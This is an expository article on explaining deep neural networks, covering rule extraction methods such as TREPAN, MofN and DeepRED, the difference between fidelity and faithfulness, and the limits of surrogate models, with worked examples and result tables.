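# Making the reasoning of deep networks transparent: rule extraction, built-in knowledge and knowledge graphs

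## What it means for a network's reasoning to be transparent

A neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of numbers to turn an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. A deep network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic. Deep networks now do most automatic image recognition, translation and conversation.

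Deep networks don't give reasons for their outputs. A bank can print every number its network used to refuse a loan and still be unable to tell the applicant why. Researchers have worked on this problem for decades, and El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method for turning a trained network into readable rules to 1988. Some researchers extract rules or programs from a network after training. Others build human knowledge into the network, or tie its answers to a knowledge graph, which is a store of facts in a fixed form. All of these approaches have to account for the same arithmetic inside the network.

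### Units, weights and training

The basic part of a network is the unit. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and outputs a number that depends on the sum. The simplest kind of unit outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and both have a weight of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are true, so it computes AND. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, one true input is enough, so the same weights compute OR.

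| x₁ | x₂ | Weighted sum | Output at threshold 1.5 (AND) | Output at threshold 0.5 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

No choice of weights and threshold lets a single unit compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold, because one true input must give 1. The threshold could not be negative, because two false inputs must give 0. But two numbers that each exceed a non-negative threshold also exceed it when added together, so the unit would output 1 for two true inputs as well. Adding a hidden layer, a row of units between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. One hidden unit computes OR, another computes AND, and both feed an output unit with weights 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. The output is then 1 only when OR is on and AND is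 off, which is XOR.

Training finds the weights and thresholds. The jump from 0 to 1 is too abrupt for the mathematics of training, so most networks use a smoother curve, such as the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which converts any sum s to a value between 0 and 1. A cost function measures how far the network's outputs are from the known answers. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the cost, which is how fast the cost would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. The usual cost function rewards correct answers but has no term that rewards weights a person could read.

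### From one unit to a rule, and from many units to none

A rule is an if-then statement over named conditions. In logical notation ∧ stands for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", so "if A and not B, then C" becomes A ∧ ¬B → C.

A single threshold unit translates into rules without any loss. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, works through a unit with five true-or-false inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a threshold of 9. Three rules cover every case in which its output y is true:

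- x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ → y
- x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₅ → y
- x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₅ → y

In the second rule, x₁ and x₂ contribute 10 and a false x₅ subtracts nothing. Neither x₃ nor x₄ can lower the sum, so it stays above 9. Without the condition ¬x₅, the rule would fail, because a true x₅ could lower the sum to 6.

Craven points out that an exact set of rules exists for any network whose inputs and outputs each take a finite number of values, because the number of possible inputs is also finite. In the worst case, the rules can list every input with its output. That list has 32 lines for five true-or-false inputs and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ lines for a hundred. The difficulty with large networks is therefore finding a set of rules short enough to read, and the network's structure gives little help with that.

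One obstacle to transparency is that a network's knowledge is spread across its weights. Craven wrote about networks with hundreds or thousands of weights, and large language models now have billions. A person can understand how one weight affects one sum, but no single weight holds a fact or a policy that a reader could look up.

Layers also compose nonlinearly, so an input has no fixed effect. In the XOR network, switching x₁ on turns the output on if x₂ is off, but turns it off if x₂ is on. In a deep network, the effect of one input may depend on thousands of others, through many layers.

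The hidden units that gradient descent produces also have no labels. The labels "OR" and "AND" in the XOR network came from a person who set the weights by hand, but learned units often match no idea that a person already has. Craven describes the common case, a distributed representation, in which a meaningful property corresponds to a pattern across many hidden units and each unit helps represent many properties. This makes the network hard to understand by examining one unit at a time.

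### What to measure

Researchers judge an extracted explanation by several standards, and the differences between them matter for everything that follows. Accuracy is the share of test cases, meaning cases kept out of training, on which a model gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an extracted model gives the same output as the network. For n test cases xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, a network f and an extracted model g:

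- accuracy of g = (number of cases with g(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n
- fidelity of g to f = (number of cases with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

The second formula, for fidelity, does not use the correct answers, so an extracted model that copies the network's mistakes gains fidelity and loses accuracy. Accuracy can even exceed fidelity. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees, which are branching sequences of tests, from networks that recognised promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The trees were correct on 87.6% of test cases but agreed with their networks on only 85.7%.

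Comprehensibility is how well a person can follow an explanation, and there is no agreed formula for it. Craven and Shavlik describe it as problematic to measure, so they count the tests and symbols in each tree instead. Other researchers count rules and the conditions in each rule. These counts are convenient, but they leave out much of what makes an explanation easy to follow. For example, a rule about "feature 17" may be only one line long, but a loan officer cannot understand it without knowing what feature 17 is.

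*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) offers a stricter test, under which a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in reasonable time. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent by this test than a compact network. Comprehensibility and fidelity are therefore in tension, since the easy way to raise fidelity is to add more rules for the exceptions.

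An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output, not just a computation with the same result. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In such a case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation.

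### Same answers, different computations

High fidelity is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a bank wants to flag a loan file for review when either the applicant's form or the credit bureau's report lists an existing debt, but not both. Two networks, each with two hidden units, perform this task.

In network A, one hidden unit turns on when at least one record lists a debt, and the other turns on when both do. The output flags the file when the first unit is on and the second is off. In network B, one hidden unit turns on when only the form lists a debt, and the other turns on when only the bureau's report does. The output flags the file when either unit is on.

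The two networks give the same output for all four possible files. The rules "form ∧ ¬bureau → flag" and "bureau ∧ ¬form → flag" therefore have 100% fidelity for both networks, but they are faithful only to B, which has a hidden unit for each rule. A has no unit for either. If A loses its "both" unit, it starts flagging files in which the two records agree about a debt. If B loses its "form alone" unit, it misses half of the mismatches. An engineer who used the two rules to predict how A would fail would look for the wrong fault.

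Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the research on faithfulness rests on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Networks A and B are a counterexample. Zenon Pylyshyn drew a similar distinction in cognitive science, as *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) recounts. He called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture. Fidelity is evidence of weak equivalence, while faithfulness requires something closer to strong equivalence.

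Such pairs also exist outside invented examples. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, pixel by pixel. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from gradient descent with the picture as its target. Because each network's input is a position in the image, the researchers could display every hidden unit's behaviour as an image. The evolved network came close to having separate parts for separate features of the picture. The network trained by gradient descent had split single features into redundant fragments and mixed them together. The comparison shows that networks can produce identical output in very different ways, though one small picture is little evidence of how often this happens in large models.

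If two systems give the same output for every input, we can only tell them apart by looking inside. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) measures how much this helps. It compares a network with feedback loops to a simple one-way chain, and the outputs of the two follow identical statistics at the moment of response. Recording one interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

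A more common failure can arise when a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate a network, matches the network on the available data by exploiting correlations in it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example from criminal justice. Where criminal history and age correlate with race, a surrogate could predict arrest from race and match most outputs of a network that never used race. *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that the opposite error is also possible, because a surrogate with perfect fidelity can rely on entirely different features from the network's and so conceal a bias that the network has. Testing both models on unusual inputs that break the correlation can expose these failures, since the models may then give different outputs.

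Inspecting a network's internals can also leave more than one explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest cut away, and an average of about 536 ways to read each one as a circuit of logic gates. Matching the whole network's output is again a test of fidelity, applied here to a part. They also tried a stricter test, in which they altered internal values and checked whether the output changed as a proposed algorithm predicted. Two different algorithms passed, in 159 arrangements altogether. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may be useful without being unique, provided that it predicts and helps control behaviour.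 Still, they ask anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger models to show why it would.

Faithfulness therefore can't be measured by a simple percentage, as fidelity can. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect tests, which make different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be strictly faithful everywhere, and propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

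### Three kinds of reason for one refusal

The methods fall into three families, based on what they give as the reason for an answer. (The 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, divides the field slightly differently, into extraction, injection of knowledge and hybrid systems.) Suppose a bank's network refuses someone a loan, and the applicant asks why.

Extraction after training produces a rule that fits the network's behaviour. The bank derives a readable model from the network's inputs and outputs or from its weights. This leaves the network unchanged, so the bank can apply the method to one it already uses. The bank might tell the applicant "debt above 40% of income ∧ ¬(two years in current job) → refuse", and it can report the rule's fidelity. But the rule's fit does not establish that the network used debt and job tenure to reach the refusal, as networks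 A and B show.

Prior knowledge is the facts, rules or constraints that people give a model in addition to its training data. Building it into a network provides a rule that people wrote, or one that uses properties they named. The bank might require that an applicant in bankruptcy never receives a loan. As a soft constraint, this rule adds a penalty during training whenever the network violates it, but violations remain possible afterwards. As a hard constraint, it is part of the architecture, so the network cannot violate it. The bank could also have the network read account statements and output concepts, which are named intermediate properties such as "unstable income", for a fixed rule to combine. The applicant then hears "refused because income is unstable and debt is high". The final step does follow the rule, but the concepts may not mean what their names suggest. A model can get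 its answers right while "unstable income" tracks something else, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. Jacovi and Goldberg would have the bank test such a model as strictly as any other, because a claim of built-in interpretability still needs to be verified.

A knowledge graph can be used to explain a decision through a chain of facts. It stores each fact as a triple of the form (entity, relation, entity), such as (Warsaw, capital of, Poland). A path links triples end to end. For the refused applicant, it might run from (applicant, employed by, Harrow Mills) to (Harrow Mills, subject of, insolvency proceedings), and the bank would give the employer's insolvency as its reason. The applicant can check each link without knowing anything about neural networks, and can dispute it if the record is out of date. But if the system looked up the path after the network had produced its answer,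 the path played no part in the refusal, even if every link is true.

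## Rules learned by questioning a trained network

Query-based extraction, which the literature calls pedagogical, learns rules from a network's inputs and outputs alone, so it works even when the weights can't be read. It systematically chooses inputs, records the network's outputs and looks for a pattern. The resulting rules serve as a surrogate for the network.

*ReasonX* (2026) describes a version that takes only a few lines of code. An engineer trains a network, replaces the correct answers in a dataset with the network's outputs, and fits an ordinary decision tree to them, at most three tests deep. But data run short as the tree grows. Three even splits of 303 heart patients would leave only about 38 in each branch, too few to choose a fourth test reliably.

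TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik presented at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 1995, makes up for a shortage of cases by generating new ones and having the network classify them.

### How TREPAN builds a tree

TREPAN first runs every training case through the network and records the class the network assigns, even if it is wrong. The network serves as the oracle, meaning that its answers count as correct for the tree. The tree starts as a single node holding all the cases and grows as TREPAN adds tests.

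TREPAN needs a minimum number of cases to choose each test, which was 1,000 in the original experiments. If fewer training cases reach that point in the tree, it generates the rest. Each generated case must satisfy every test on the path to that point, such as "over 60" and "no chest pain". TREPAN draws the patient's other features at random, in proportion to how often each value occurs in the training data, and the network classifies the result. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can produce combinations that never occur in reality, such as a pregnant 80-year-old.

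Most tree-building algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the node n with the most fidelity to gain, as measured by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is TREPAN's estimate of the share of all cases that reach n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's current fidelity on those cases. A node that receives 40% of cases with a fidelity of 0.95 scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A node that receives 10% of cases with a fidelity of 0.6 scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first.

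The tests can be more elaborate than those in an ordinary tree. An m-of-n test lists n conditions and is true when at least m of them hold, so 2-of-{a, ¬b, c} means (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (¬b ∧ c). TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates the network's classes, then tries adding conditions one at a time. With each addition it either leaves m alone or raises it by one, and it keeps the changes that improve the separation. These tests suit networks because a threshold unit with equal weights computes exactly this kind of function. An AND unit with two inputs is 2-of-{x₁, x₂}, and an OR unit is 1-of-{x₁, x₂}. (Another algorithm, MofN, reads such rules from the weights themselves.)

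Craven prints a tree for recognising promoters. Its first test is true when at least four of ten conditions hold, and each condition names the letter at one position in the DNA. The ten conditions cover eight positions, because two positions appear twice with different letters. Writing the same test as ordinary rules joined by "and" would take 155 lines, even without the combinations that require two different letters at the same position. All eight positions lie near two short stretches that biologists already knew to be important in promoters, about 10 and 35 letters before the point where copying starts, so an expert could recognise what the test is about.

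A node becomes a leaf, with a final answer and no further tests, once TREPAN is confident that nearly all cases reaching it belong to one class. If every case so far has had the same class, the number of cases needed is

n = z²(1 − ε)/ε

where ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and z depends on the required confidence. With ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, z is about 1.645, so 52 cases of one class are enough. The user also sets a maximum number of tests, because a tree that matched the network everywhere might be too long to read.

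Craven later removed parts of the algorithm one at a time and tested the results on six datasets. Without m-of-n tests, trees with the same number of tests had lower fidelity on most datasets. Removing the generated cases clearly lowered fidelity on three datasets but raised it considerably on one about faults in telephone lines. The features in that dataset depend heavily on each other, so drawing them separately had produced misleading cases. Growing the tree best-first instead of one level at a time made almost no difference to fidelity, but it lets the user stop at any size.

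### How closely the trees matched

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class tasks: predicting the party of US representatives from their votes (435 people, 15 features), diagnosing heart disease (303 patients, 13 features), recognising promoters (468 DNA sequences, 57 features) and recognising protein-coding DNA (20,000 sequences, 64 features). The networks had one hidden layer of up to 40 units, or none where that worked better. TREPAN's trees had at most 15 tests. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik trained C4.5, a standard tree-learning algorithm, directly on the correct answers. All the results are for test cases.

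| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though on promoters the difference was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests. For protein coding, TREPAN used 10 tests on average and C4.5 used 155.

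On the promoter data, the tree and the network disagree on 100 − 85.7 = 14.3% of cases. Because there are only two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Let a be the share of cases on which only the network is right, and b the share on which only the tree is right. Then a + b = 14.3 and a − b = 90.6 − 87.6 = 3.0, so a = 8.65 and b = 5.65. The network is wrong on 9.4% of cases, and the tree is also wrong on 9.4 − 5.65 = 3.75%. The tree therefore reproduces only about 40% of the network's errors, and an auditor who relied on it to find them would miss the rest. For heart disease, the same calculation gives about 90%.

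Fidelity also has to be compared with a baseline, which is the agreement expected if the tree and the network made unrelated errors. Two classifiers with accuracies of 90.6% and 87.6% and unrelated errors would agree on 0.906 × 0.876 + 0.094 × 0.124 = 80.5% of cases, and the promoter tree's fidelity is only about five points higher. For heart disease, the baseline is 71.9% and the tree's fidelity is 94.1%, which is much better evidence that the tree follows the network and has not merely learned the same task.

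Allowing larger trees can raise fidelity but makes the trees more complex. In Craven's later experiments, TREPAN considered at least 10,000 cases for each test and could use up to 31 tests. Fidelity on promoters rose to 89.1%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 87.4%, but the trees referred to features about 106 times on average, up from 24.

Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that other researchers had trained to control lifts by deciding whether a lift should stop at the next floor or continue. A tree with four tests matched 89.4% of the network's decisions. The mismatches clustered where the network rated the two actions about equally. Disagreements matter less in such cases, so the percentage makes the tree look worse than it is.

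### Evolving a set of rules

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) replaces tree-building with an evolutionary search. Each candidate is a set of rules. Each rule joins conditions with "and" and proposes a class with a numerical weight. If several rules apply to a case, the class with the highest total weight wins, and a default rule covers cases that no other rule fits. The search runs for 200 generations with a population of 100 rule sets, recombining the better ones and randomly changing their rules and conditions.

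A fitness function decides which rule sets are better. For N cases xᵢ and a network NN, it is

f_acc = (number of cases with RuleSet(xᵢ) = NN(xᵢ)) / N

This score measures fidelity on the cases used in the search, though Kodavanti and colleagues call it accuracy. Some runs add a conciseness objective, f_con, which is minus the total number of conditions. The search keeps the two scores separate and favours a rule set if no other set beats it on one score while at least matching it on the other.

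The networks have two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, so they are much closer in size to Craven and Shavlik's networks than to a modern language model. The data are clinical records on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. Kodavanti and colleagues trained the networks on patients whose measurements fell in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data, and kept the patients with extreme values for a separate test.

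Adding the conciseness objective cut the average rule set from between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset and split, to between 1.5 and 14, and accuracy often improved. The smallest rule sets, averaging 1.5 conditions, came from the breast cancer data at the 80% split. They were right on 94.7% of ordinary cases and 92.5% of extreme ones, while the network scored 100% and 75.9%.

These accuracies are measured against the true diagnoses. *NeuroRule* gives no table of fidelity on held-out cases, but the accuracies put limits on it. The network made no mistakes on the ordinary breast cancer cases, so the rules' accuracy there, 94.7%, is also their fidelity. On the extreme cases, the rules were right 16.6 points more often than the network, so they must have disagreed with it on at least 16.6% of those cases, which puts their fidelity at 83.4% or lower.

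NeuroRule can also run without the original data, by drawing each feature at random from its range and recording the network's output. On ordinary cases, the resulting rules were 0.7 to 7.5 points less accurate than rules evolved on real records. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that the rules copy its behaviour there. Craven had similarly found that TREPAN's fidelity fell on three of six datasets when it drew cases evenly from all possible inputs instead of following the training data.

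### From a close match to an explanation

Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that their method can make black-box systems explainable. That conclusion depends on an argument that applies to surrogates in general, and each step of the argument can fail. The steps are that a surrogate that closely matches the network on test cases has captured what matters about the network, that it will therefore match on other cases too, that two models that give the same answers give them for the same reasons, and that a person who can follow the surrogate therefore knows why the network answers as it does.

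A close match can miss the part of a network that makes it useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict numbers, and fitted a linear surrogate, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, to each. For a network f and surrogate g, the measure of fidelity was

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

which is the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces. (Statisticians call this kind of measure R².) On data about medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92. Against the real costs, however, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78.

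The network outperformed that plain linear model because of its nonlinear behaviour, which a linear surrogate cannot represent. The surrogate also scored lower than the plain linear model (0.67 against 0.78), but this gap could be much smaller in other cases. If a network's errors had no linear relation to its inputs, the best linear imitation of the network would be the same as the best linear fit to the costs. The gap must therefore come from systematic errors in this network or from details of the fitting.

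A surrogate that matches a network on some inputs may not match it on others. Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. Linear fidelity was about 0.65 in that range and 0.29 in the poorest tenth. In the richest tenth it was again about 0.65, even though the network's errors had grown so much that the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. Because 0.65 is not a high score, this experiment shows the risk of new kinds of input more than it tests close surrogates. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from equality on every input in a domain, which requires a formal check.

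More complex networks are also harder to match. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) examines local surrogates, which imitate a network only near one input. As the networks grew more complex, the fidelity of linear surrogates fell most steeply. Ordinary decision trees also lost fidelity, because each test makes a straight cut on one feature while a deep network's boundaries curve. Trees with gradual tests matched the networks better, but a person can't answer a gradual test with a simple yes or no.

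The least supported inference is that models that give the same answers do so for the same reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one word at a time and recorded how far each deletion shifted a model's preference between "yes" and "no". Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation (where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for preferences on the full text but only 0.17 for the effects of deletions.

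Two models that both separate "yes" questions from "no" questions will correlate strongly whatever else they do, which explains part of this kind of gap. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted whole sentences, the medians were 0.72 and 0.45, and most of the difference disappeared once they analysed the "yes" and "no" questions separately. None of the models had been trained to imitate another for this test, so a purpose-built surrogate might do better, although the results give no reason to assume that it would.

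People may not notice when a surrogate's reasons differ from those of the model it explains. *How do I fool you?* found that experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust a classifier that used race and gender when they saw a misleading surrogate that left both out.

Whether a person can follow the surrogate also needs checking, because a tree with few tests can still be hard to understand. Craven's printed tree for protein-coding DNA has only two tests, but one requires at least 11 of 13 conditions and the other at least 14 of 28. Each condition is that a particular three-letter sequence is present or absent. There are about 40 million ways to choose 14 conditions from 28. A biologist could apply the tree to a sequence by counting, but would struggle to say what pattern it detects.

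### Using the surrogate instead of the network

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues against explaining an opaque model with a second, surrogate model, and in favour of models that are interpretable from the start. Defenders of surrogates can accept much of this criticism and reply that a good surrogate is useful as a model in its own right. If a hospital makes its diagnoses with a decision tree extracted from a network, the path through the tree is the computation that produced the diagnosis, so the explanation is faithful. The hospital then needs to know the tree's accuracy, not its fidelity to a network it no longer uses.

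On this view, the hospital needs the network only to train the tree and can discard it afterward. The network can label as many generated cases as the tree needs, and it may correct some errors in the original labels. TREPAN beat C4.5 on all four tasks, which supports this view, although C4.5 had no m-of-n tests. Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which has those tests and learns directly from the original labels, and TREPAN beat it on all four tasks too. In Craven's later experiments, however, an improved version of ID2-of-3 predicted the stress pattern of English words more accurately than TREPAN (85.3% to 83.9%).

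NeuroRule's results are mixed too. Kodavanti and colleagues also ran the same evolutionary search directly on the true diagnoses and compared the resulting rules across datasets, splits and types of test case. Rules learned from the network were more accurate in 15 of 18 comparisons without the conciseness objective, but in only 8 of 18 with it. Learning from the network therefore gave no clear benefit for rule sets short enough to read, though the method would still be useful to someone who had the network but not the original data.

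Replacing the network with a tree can also reduce accuracy. On promoters, TREPAN's tree makes about three more errors per hundred cases than the network. A laboratory that keeps the network to avoid those errors should treat the tree's rules as guesses about how the network works. It can test them by changing the inputs that appear in the rules and checking the network's output.

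## Rules read from weights and hidden units

Weight-based extraction, which the literature calls decompositional, derives rules from a network's internals instead of inferring them from its answers. It finds rules for individual hidden and output units, then combines them into rules that link the inputs to the answer. These rules seem more likely to be faithful to the network than a surrogate tree, because they are derived from the parts that do the computing. But every method discards something along the way, and how faithful the rules are depends on what it discards.

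### Searching the weights of one unit

A rule for a threshold unit is a set of conditions that pushes the unit's weighted sum past the threshold whatever the other inputs are, as in Craven's five-input example. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) describe SUBSET, a search for such sets. It is their version of methods that other researchers published in 1988 and 1991.

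In their example, a unit A has four true-or-false inputs. B, C and D have equal weights, and E has the same weight with a minus sign. Suppose the weights are 1 and −1 and the threshold is 1.5. SUBSET tries single conditions first, and none is enough. No pair is enough either, because B and C contribute 2 but a true E would bring the sum down to 1. Four sets of three conditions succeed:

- B ∧ C ∧ D → A
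- B ∧ C ∧ ¬E → A
- B ∧ D ∧ ¬E → A
- C ∧ D ∧ ¬E → A

The search also finds the set of all four conditions, but drops it because the shorter rules already cover that case.

The problem is the number of sets. The sign of an input's weight determines whether the input helps by being true or by being false, so a set either includes the input in that form or omits it. That gives 2ⁿ sets for n inputs, which is 16 for four inputs and about a million for twenty. A unit connected to all 228 inputs of one of Towell and Shavlik's networks would have about 4 × 10⁶⁸ sets.

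Programs therefore limit the search. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik instead capped the number of rules per unit, and got more than 300 from each network. With either limit, the extracted rules can miss cases in which a unit turns on.

### Grouping the weights

The four rules for A amount to a single m-of-n test, which Towell and Shavlik write as "3 of {B, C, D, not(E)}". Their algorithm MofN looks for such tests directly, on the principle that inputs with similar weights are interchangeable. It has six steps:

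1. Sort the links into each hidden and output unit into groups with similar weights, joining the two closest groups repeatedly until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that make no difference. MofN first checks by arithmetic whether a group could ever move the sum across the threshold. It then switches off each remaining group on the training examples and removes the group if the unit never changes state.
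4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights fixed, because the earlier steps have changed when each unit turns on.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, rewrite that rule without weights. If this would take more than five rules, leave it alone.

Suppose a unit has a threshold of 11 and seven links, four with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average of 6.1. One heavy link and all four light ones add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold. Two heavy links alone add up to 12.2, which is above it. The light links never affect whether the unit reaches its threshold, so step 3 removes them and the rule becomes "2 of 3".

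Step 6 can turn one rule into several. In Towell and Shavlik's example, the original rule is true when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. It becomes three rules, each requiring a different combination of true conditions: two from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second.

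MofN avoids the exponential search, and its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit. However, steps 2 to 4 edit the network. The rules from step 5 express the edited network exactly, but they describe the original only as far as the edits preserved its behaviour.

The method also depends on two assumptions, one of which is that every unit is nearly on or nearly off. A unit with an output of 0.5 would contribute half its weight, which a true-or-false condition can't represent. An engineer can make this assumption more accurate by steepening the curve that converts a unit's summed input into its output.

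The other assumption is that hidden units keep their meaning during training, which is harder to enforce. The networks came from KBANN, a program that converts human rules into a network's starting weights, so each hidden unit began with a name from those rules. MofN gives the same name to the rule it extracts. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable in their trained networks. They also warn that a network with no unit for a concept it needs will often adapt an existing unit, which makes the old name misleading.

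### MofN on two problems from biology

Towell and Shavlik tested both algorithms on promoters and on splice junctions, the boundaries in DNA between the parts a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when making a protein. They used 106 sequences for the promoter task, half of them promoters, and 1,000 for the splice-junction task. The starting rules, taken from biology papers and textbooks, were right on 50% of the promoter cases and 61% of the splice-junction cases, mostly by classifying sequences as negative.

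The agreement figures are for training examples, not test cases:

| Problem | Method | Agreement with network | Agreement where network is right | Agreement where network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

On promoter test cases, MofN's rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than rules from SUBSET or from programs that learn rules without a network. On splice junctions, the network, MofN and C4.5 did not differ significantly in accuracy, and SUBSET was much worse.

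The last column of the table shows that the rules, like TREPAN's promoter tree, predict the networks' mistakes poorly. The networks made few mistakes on their training examples, so these percentages are based on few cases, but the pattern is the same in all four rows.

Towell and Shavlik think that MofN sometimes improves on a network by removing small weights that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. Their experiments on artificial problems support this, since in all but one case MofN recovered the correct concept from fewer examples than the network needed. Removing these weights can make the rules more accurate than the network, but the rules then leave out part of what the network was doing, including the part that caused its errors.

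MofN's rules were much easier to read than SUBSET's. The printed set for promoters has nine rules, while SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. None of the nine rules uses the starting theory's conditions about the twist of the DNA, which is also a biological result. But five of the nine contain weights, such as 4.0 times one count plus 1.5 times another minus 1.5 times a third. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network's 3,000 links.

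### Why rules multiply with depth

MofN depends on units that are named from the start, which ordinary networks lack. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction and found that most methods suit only shallow networks. A method for a deep network without named units has to eliminate the hidden units from its final rules, leaving only inputs.

DeepRED extracts rules one layer at a time. Zilke developed it in a master's thesis at TU Darmstadt, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, by extending an earlier algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. DeepRED runs the training examples through the network and records the output of every hidden unit. It then uses C4.5 to fit a tree that predicts the network's output from the last hidden layer, which yields rules such as "unit 2 above 0.5 ∧ unit 4 at most 0.3 → class 1". For each condition in these rules, C4.5 fits another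 tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. This repeats back to the inputs. Because C4.5 chooses the cut-off points, units no longer have to be nearly on or off.

DeepRED then has one rule set for each pair of neighbouring layers, and merges them by substitution. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each condition has four rules that describe when it is true. Any of the four can replace the condition, so the single rule becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. If each substitute also has three conditions, the 64 rules have nine conditions each. Substituting once more turns each of them into 4⁹ = 262,144 rules, or about 16.8 million in total. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and repeated conditions as it goes, which makes the real numbers smaller, but substitution still multiplies the number of rules.

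Zilke ran DeepRED 141 times on five small networks, with limits of 24 hours and about 10 gigabytes of memory per run. About 46% of the runs hit a limit, and all the memory failures happened during merging. On a network that separated handwritten zeros from other digits, only 4 of 21 runs finished. One of the failed runs had extracted 275,104 rules but ran out of time while calculating their fidelity.

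| Network | DeepRED | C4.5 fitted to the network's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten zeros | 94% fidelity, 120,426 conditions | 94% fidelity, 8 conditions |
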